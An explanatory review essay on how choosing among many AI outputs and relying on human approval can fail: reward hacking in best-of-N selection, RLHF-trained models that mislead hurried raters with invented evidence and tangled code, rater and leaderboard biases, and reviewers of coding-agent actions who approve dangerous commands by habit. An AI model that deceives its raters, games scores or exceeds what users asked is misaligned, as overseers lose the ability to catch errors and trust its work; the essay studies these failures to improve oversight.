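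The researchers tried the check on published data for 13 reward models and five kinds of task, with 32 outputs per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of outputs was worse than average. With three of the reward models, picking the highest-scoring of several programs was worse than taking one at random, by as much as 17 percentage points. They then used half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. The limit raised accuracy by 9 points in the six bad combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65, since most had no problem to fix.

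The check predicted very well where a limit would help, scoring 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary measure, how often a reward model ranks outputs correctly, scored 0.972, and the difference could be chance. The ordinary measure was therefore a better warning in practice than the simulations would suggest, though the new check also shows at which N the trouble starts.

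A limit that works at one scale may fail at larger ones. Suppose the score is badly wrong only for the top 1 in 10,000 outputs. The best of 100 will come from that group 1 percent of the time, so a test at that scale would almost certainly miss the problem. The best of 10,000 will come from that group 63 percent of the time.

### Penalising unusual outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start from the idea that reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike those they were trained on. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. Training the second network requires prompts, but nobody has to judge the answers.

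They tested this with a small Llama model on three sets of questions. The penalty network had seen answers only to school mathematics problems like those in the first set. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
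| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three sets, and the improvement on the third was very large. But on two of them, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most typical answer, worked better than using the reward model's score with or without the penalty. This suggests the reward model was poor for these questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a penalty would add to a good one.

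Preferring typical answers makes sense when most of a model's answers are right, or when its wrong answers vary widely. People most need many samples on problems that the model rarely solves, but preferring typical answers is riskier there because a correct answer that appears once in 100 samples may well look unusual.

### Selecting less sharply

A user can also draw many outputs without always taking the top-scoring one. Soft best-of-N picks an output at random, with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the output's score. With λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. A moderate value spreads the choice over several high-scoring outputs, so a single overrated output is less likely to be chosen. However, the user will sometimes pass over a top output that deserved its score.

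Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a score they had deliberately made wrong for the highest-scoring answers. When the score was wrong for the top 5 percent, the best λ gave about 10 percent more true quality than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Finding the best λ, like choosing a limit on N, required knowing the true quality of a sample of answers. If the score is misleading throughout, the best λ is zero, which means ignoring the score.

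*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of λ in a less artificial setting, robotics. A model proposed movements for a simulated robot arm, and a second simulation predicted what each movement would do and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the second simulation, such as a wrong estimate of how strongly the arm responds to commands.

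Despite these errors, choosing among 75 movements was better on average than taking the first one over 60 task settings. The robot completed its task safely in 47.0 percent of runs, up from 43.8 percent, and broke a safety rule in 9.1 percent, down from 10.3 percent. With a perfect simulation, the figures would have been 49.8 and 4.5 percent. Choosing with the flawed scores achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations. In some settings, which the researchers picked to illustrate the problem, choosing among more movements made the results worse. When the robot had to put down a banana, violations rose from 40 percent with 5 movements to 80 percent with 50, though there were only ten runs at each number.

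Softer selection helped modestly. When the simulation underestimated the arm's response, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. When the error was noise in object positions, the improvement was much smaller, and no single λ was best for every kind of error. Changing the weights of safety and progress in the score helped in some cases and hurt in others.

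Rejecting every movement that the simulation predicts to be unsafe does not solve the problem either. When Khattar and colleagues applied this rule to a fixed set of decisions, the number in which the robot would still choose an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger set of candidates contains more movements that make good progress but break a rule in a way the simulation fails to detect, and no combination of the simulation's own predictions can identify them.

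## Answers and models chosen by human raters

A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers, so anything that leads people to choose the worse answer can distort its scores. Developers also use human choices to compare models on public leaderboards, where visitors vote for the better of two answers.

### How a choice becomes a habit

The usual way to train on such choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model typically gives each answer a score r, and predicts that people will choose answer A over answer B with probability

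1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose raters choose the more assertive of two equally accurate answers 60 percent of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score assertive answers about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. The next stage of training magnifies the preference. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. In theory, training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's reward score. Soft best-of-N uses the same weighting. If λ is 10 and the model originally wrote assertively half the time, the odds of an assertive answer become 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1, which means the model now writes assertively about 98 percent of the time.

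One rater's mistake can spread in the same way. If many people have judged similar answers, the reward model will mostly average out the mistake. But if only one comparison covers a type of question, it may decide how the reward model scores every later answer of that type. Unlike a wrong pick among ten poems, which gives one person a bad poem, a wrong pick used in training can affect what the model tells everyone else.

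### An experiment with hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. The models are now outdated and were small even for the time, but the raters were real people with money at stake.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a rater would have had to read well over 1,000 words a minute to finish one. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct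 if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model that had learned from human judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. For 250 questions per task, the raters then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

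| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading version, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

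The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The increase in errors was also widespread among the raters, rather than confined to a few gullible people. Between 71 and 90 percent of them, depending on the version, made more errors after the training than before it.

Wrong arguments from the untrained model were often easy to spot. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model stuck to its answer and supported it with invented or selectively quoted evidence. Once it made up figures on the economic benefits of open-access journals, and the rater cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their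 own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and people mistook their remaining errors for correct answers far less often. The flawed scores therefore caused the problem. This leaves open whether real developers' scores are flawed in the same way.

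### The missing stories

The effect reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* would probably be weaker in a sounder training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the model received only the beginning of each story, which GPT-4o judged to be too little to answer between 86 and 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. The model therefore had no way to learn which answers were right and could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

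They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The original result therefore depended on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text.

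Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were part of the design, because real raters often lack the time to check a long document. Many raters do lack the time, but the original paper doesn't mention the limits and describes its training as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the story from the model answering the questions.

The critique is also limited, because it reran only one of the three versions and did so without human raters. It found milder faults in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but did not test how much they mattered. The experiment's remaining findings are still worrying, because they show that a model trained to please a judge who hasn't seen the evidence can also fool hurried people who have it in front of them. It is not known how often ordinary training has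 this effect. Chandna and colleagues agree that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Tone, labels and expectations

Raters can favour worse answers even when nobody has trained a model to persuade them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or very confidently. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers more carefully. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in normal ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had more.

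Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In a separate test, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating far more than a factual error did, so a reward model trained on such ratings would learn only weakly to avoid factual errors. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, because they knew what they were looking for. They also tested early models, and newer models' errors may be harder to find whatever the tone.

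A label can change people's choices without any change to the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They asked 556 people which of two passages matched the style better, and put the same question to 13 AI models:

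| How often judges chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

In Haverals and Martin's study, people chose GPT-4's passages 13.7 percentage points more often when they believed a human had written them than when they knew GPT-4 had. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether such beliefs cause liking or follow from it, but Haverals and Martin assigned the labels at random, so the belief must have influenced the choice. Some of the effect may be due to Queneau's fame, because the human label named him. Plainer labels had a similar effect on the AI judges, but Haverals and Martin did not test them on people. The AI judges' bias was about two and a half times as large as people's, which is a problem for anyone who replaces human raters with AI to get more neutral judgments.

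People's ratings of a model can also depend on what they were told about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, draft a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, a third of them read an accurate page about their model, a third read a page describing a stronger model, and a third read one describing a weaker model. Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed after use but didn't close. The quality of what people produced depended on the real model and not measurably on the description.

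The researchers also found that changes in people's opinions during the session had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the model had met expectations, and no clear correlation with the quality of the person's work. They conclude that users were "still rating the pitch, not the product". The evidence that the quality of the work didn't affect opinions is weak. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about the same as the raters had with one another. Such noisy scores could easily hide a real relationship.

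Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, but voters on Chatbot Arena don't know which models they are comparing. Hiding the names should remove most of the effect of labels and expectations, unless voters can recognise a model by its style. An assertive tone can still sway voters, because the tone is part of the answer.

People's taste for agreeable answers seems to have limits. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants chose whether to keep a model for a later task without knowing which one they had used. They disliked chatbots that were more flattering than the baseline model. The paper's explanation is that companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users want. If so, training on preferences won't keep making models more flattering, but it also won't reduce flattery to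 the level that would serve users best.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A common remedy for unreliable raters is to ask more of them. Whether this works depends on why they are wrong. Suppose a rater's judgment of an answer is

Q + B + E,

where Q is the answer's true quality, B is an error that all raters make about this answer, and E is an error specific to the rater. If the individual errors are independent, the average judgment of n raters has an error with variance

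var(B) + var(E)/n.

When both variances are 1, the total is 2 for one rater, 1.1 for ten and 1.001 for a thousand. Going from ten raters to a thousand reduces the total only slightly, because nearly all of the remaining error is shared. One rater's misreading of a question contributes to E, while a confident tone that makes every rater overlook the same factual error contributes to B.

Adding raters to a majority vote can do harm, because a larger panel is more likely to approve a wrong answer that convinces more than half of the people who see it. In the first row of the results from Wen and colleagues, a single rater accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority of 11 raters would accept 27 percent before the training and 85 percent after it. In reality, some wrong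 answers convince nearly everyone and others almost nobody, so the change would be smaller, but a panel would still approve the most persuasive ones.

Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed fairly well on which answers contained factual errors, but they still missed errors even when the researchers combined several people's marks for each answer. The researchers suggest using trained and well-paid raters as a partial remedy. But Wen and colleagues' raters had practised and could earn bonuses for being right, so training and pay are probably not enough without more time or better tools for checking.

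### The best of 27 models

The same distinction helps with a dispute about Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula like the one for reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. The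 paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Readers of the leaderboard saw the model Meta chose but not how many versions it had tested. It is hard to say how many points this selection added. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. One part of their paper gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of quality among the versions. The size of the gain does depend on this assumption, so neither figure measures what Meta gained. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

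Singh and colleagues also ran a small real test, in which they submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that error. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena is also correct that fresh votes remove this bias, which is known as the winner's curse.

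New votes do not remove errors that voters share. If a company picks the version whose tone voters like best, new voters will probably like it too, and its score will stay high. The researchers' second pair of models, two versions of one system, scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena says that such tests help companies find their best models and that this is good for everyone. That argument is reasonable if voters prefer what is actually better and the company releases the version they chose.

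The second condition was not met for Llama 4. Willison reproduces an April 2025 statement in which the site said that Meta's listed model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site promised to add the downloadable version and tighten its rules.

A company can also train directly on what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to real voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one benchmark without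 getting much better in general.

The researchers asked the site to publish every score, including those of discarded versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, for instance to three. The site first answered that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison criticised this for missing the point, since a single published score is the problem if nobody knows how many others there were. In its longer reply, LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. If more than ten versions had been in testing at the same time, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This would deal with the winner's curse and give readers some indication of how many versions had been tested. But LMArena did not offer to publish the discarded scores, and its *Celebrating Community Impact* counts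 more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside some 400 public ones.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site has ranked models using reward models as well as votes since July. The reward models are based on millions of past user preferences. They can score a new model without waiting for votes, but they will also repeat mistakes that past voters had in common. In October the site added an index of agents' unauthorised actions, false attributions and "deceptive completion", problems that a voter comparing two polished answers could easily miss.

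## Human review of AI-written code over time

The raters in those experiments judged a limited number of answers, and a confident tone or a missing fact could mislead them about any of those answers. People who review code from AI agents may do it every working day for months, and their standards can drift in that time. Many software projects depend on these reviewers because code that passes its tests may still be unfit to merge. If reviewers habituate, reviews that worked well in the first week may catch far fewer problems by the thirtieth.

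### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of drift in public records from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The records run from January to July 2025 and cover pull requests by five coding agents, chiefly GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The study followed the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total.

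They compared each person's early reviews with the same person's later ones. A monthly average could rise simply because strict reviewers left and lenient ones joined, even if nobody's standards changed. When the researchers split each person's reviews at the midpoint, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the early half to 36.8 percent in the late half. They also sorted the reviews into tenths by how many agent changes the reviewer had already seen:

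| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for a revision | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The gap in approval is wider here because approval rose gradually and the table compares the start and end of that rise. The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71 to 88 percent.

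About 52 percent of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That time includes nights and waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

### Better code or weaker checks

To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved the change in 37.8 percent of these reviews, compared with 30.7 percent for agents' work. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents' work. General leniency is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in approvals of agents' work. However, the comparison pools all reviewers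 each month instead of following individuals over time, because only 26 reviewers of agent code had enough reviews in both the earlier and later periods.

The researchers offer three explanations for the rise. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have delayed their reviews, which still ended in approval. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation, because they would expect a reviewer with well-founded trust to approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. Instead, people whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left about half a comment less per review, while people with stable rates commented about as much as before.

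This argument is weaker than it looks because comments mostly record the problems a reviewer found and are poor evidence of how hard the reviewer looked. If the agents had started to write better code, careful reviewers would have approved more and commented less, and both changes would have been largest in the same reviewers. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They show that the typical code change stayed about the same size, but that doesn't rule out a large improvement in quality.

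They also report that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which would be evidence against new agent versions as the cause. But reviewers gained experience as time passed, so the two are hard to separate. Even in this analysis, approval rose with experience for only 65 percent of reviewers.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of falling effort in the wording of the comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but none of the four measures of wording, which included the variety of the vocabulary and how often comments pointed to specific code, declined steadily. They call the rise in approval small and say that records of defects discovered after merging would be the cleanest test of what caused it. Even those records could mislead, because better agents might reduce the number of defects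 while reviewers caught a smaller share of them.

A better experiment would hold the code constant. Researchers could prepare a set of changes of known quality, some with a planted fault, and randomly decide whether each reviewer sees a given change in the first weeks or several months later. If only the agents had improved, reviewers would treat these changes the same way at both times. If reviewers accepted more of the faulty ones later, how they review would have changed.

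To tell earned trust from habituation, the researchers would also need to control what reviewers saw between stages. They could randomly assign reviewers to agent code with faults in either 5 or 30 percent of changes. Reviewers who base their trust on evidence should relax much more in the 5 percent group, whereas habituated reviewers would relax in both. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in missed faults from 30 to 40 percent, a study would need about 350 planted faults at each stage. Giving 400 reviewers one planted fault each per stage would be enough to detect the overall change, but comparing the two groups would take more reviewers. The projects would have to agree beforehand, and somebody would have to remove the planted faults before they reached users.

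### Why people miss rare faults

Psychologists studied lapses of this kind long before coding agents existed. In 1948 Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional signals notice fewer of them as the watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

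A related finding fits code review better because it holds even when people can look for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that was only sometimes there. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

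Experts also tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's regular breast screening, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

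*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but that rarity does not consistently reduce their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift was larger when participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely get such quick feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the published average is too high.

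If Wolfe's figures did apply to code, improving the agents so that faults were ten times rarer would cut the number that get past review only about fivefold. If 10 percent of 1,000 changes had faults and reviewers missed 16 percent of those, 16 faults would get through. If only 1 percent had faults but the miss rate rose to 30 percent, three would get through.

### Approving an agent's actions in bulk

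The GitHub reviewers approved code well under half of the time, so code that needed work was probably too common for rarity to explain their drift. Dangerous actions by agents are much rarer. Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, and nearly all of these requests are harmless.

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93 percent of requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, it reported 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were fine.

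For a more direct test, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which allows most actions without human approval and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

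Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and some of those who got through 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start. Still, 13.6 percent is so low that real users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and miss about half.

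Developers' own accounts also suggest that bulk approval is widespread. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. Of these users, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than among the others. People who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents approved actions without close review more often than people who had not (70 percent compared with 43 percent), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

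In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. About 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people do pay more attention when the risk is higher. Because these are self-reports, they may well overstate how careful people are.

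Rationing approval requests works only if each request shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including lost data, leaked passwords and security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run an ordinary setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. People mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often bulk approval leads to harm.

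### What happens when the volume doubles

Reviewers who are just as diligent as before can also let more faults through if agents produce more code but review time stays the same. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output.

Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for agents' changes, and one change in ten contains a fault. With 20 changes a day, each gets 12 minutes, and the reviewer misses a quarter of the faults. Suppose also that every minute of reading gives the same chance of finding a fault that is still there. The chance of missing it after t minutes is then 0.25^(t/12), which gives these results:

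| Changes per day | Minutes for each | Faulty changes | Miss rate | Faults passed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 1 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 12 | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 80 | 3 | 8 | 71% | 5.7 |

Going from 20 changes to 40 quadruples the number of faults that get through, because twice as many arrive and the reviewer misses twice the share. In general, if the miss rate starts at m, doubling the volume multiplies the faults that get through by 2/√m. This factor is larger for more careful reviewers, so someone who initially missed only 4 percent would let through ten times as many.

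To keep the number at 0.5 a day with 40 changes, the agents would have to cut their fault rate from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. The example ignores that rarer faults might be easier to miss and that reviewers get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent this reviewer all of an agent's actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only 64 percent of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the simulation to real people.

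### Rotation, planted faults and fewer reviews

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many agent changes, but they did not test this. Rotation could help if reviewers become less attentive as they each see more agent changes. If attention falls because of the total volume of changes instead, rotation would only spread the same overload over more people. A newcomer to a project may also miss faults that a regular reviewer would catch.

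Planted faults have more evidence behind them, though it comes from visual search. Many countries require airports to project fake threats onto X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised detection without significantly increasing false alarms. The added displays worked about equally well whether they came in a single block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered through the task, with a T in all of them.

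The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, which is a problem for code because its faults vary widely. A reviewer who keeps finding planted deletion commands may get better at spotting those and no better at spotting a subtle error in logic. Planted faults also take up reviewing time. In the example above, adding two faulty changes to a day of 20 would leave about 11 minutes for each change and raise the miss rate from 25 to 28 percent, so the planted faults would have to improve detection by more than three points to be worthwhile. Adding a second reviewer may work as well, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen.

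Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed to remove the effect of rarity in earlier experiments, including recording people on video and making them wait before they could answer. Making reviewers pause before they can approve code may therefore achieve little.

Another option is to send people fewer, better-chosen decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Whether this helps depends on how well the system chooses. Suppose the reviewer with 40 changes a day reads only half of them, for 12 minutes each, and the rest go through unread. If the chosen half contains a share q of the four faults, 4 − 3q faults get through. Two get through when the reviewer reads everything quickly, so selective review does better only if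 q is above two-thirds, and choosing at random would do worse because q would average one-half.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules that told the system to allow, refuse or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. Their rules mostly told the system to ask, and they then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

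Automated checks have done better in tests, but they also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Zhong and colleagues propose instead that the agent work on a provisional copy of the user's files and the user review all the changes once at the end. They built this system and tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. This approach protects files only if the user reads the final list of changes, and it can't undo the leak of a password. Some evidence suggests that people look harder at one large decision than at many small ones. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 percent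 of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Plans probably need changing more often than commands do, so attention may explain only part of the difference.

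## Choosing among AI-generated ideas and research proposals

A reviewer of agent requests can approve nearly all of them and usually be right, but someone choosing among 20 product ideas has to reject nearly all of them, usually without being able to test them first. People seem able to benefit from choosing among ideas if they get them early enough to compare them. It is harder to tell whether they benefit when choosing research ideas, because an idea that experts like on paper may fail when somebody tries it.

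### The same assistant before and after the cut

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams of students in China 40 minutes to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 checking. The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an assistant built on the language model DeepSeek V3.2 only while collecting ideas (early access), only while choosing (late access), throughout, or never. The early and late teams used it about equally often. Four experts scored every submitted proposal without knowing which group it came from.

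| Access to the assistant | Ideas written down before the cut | Proposals submitted | Average creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| Late | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Early | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |

(A fifth group had early access with a standing warning against relying on the assistant. They copied less from it, but their scores were not measurably different from those of the other early teams.)

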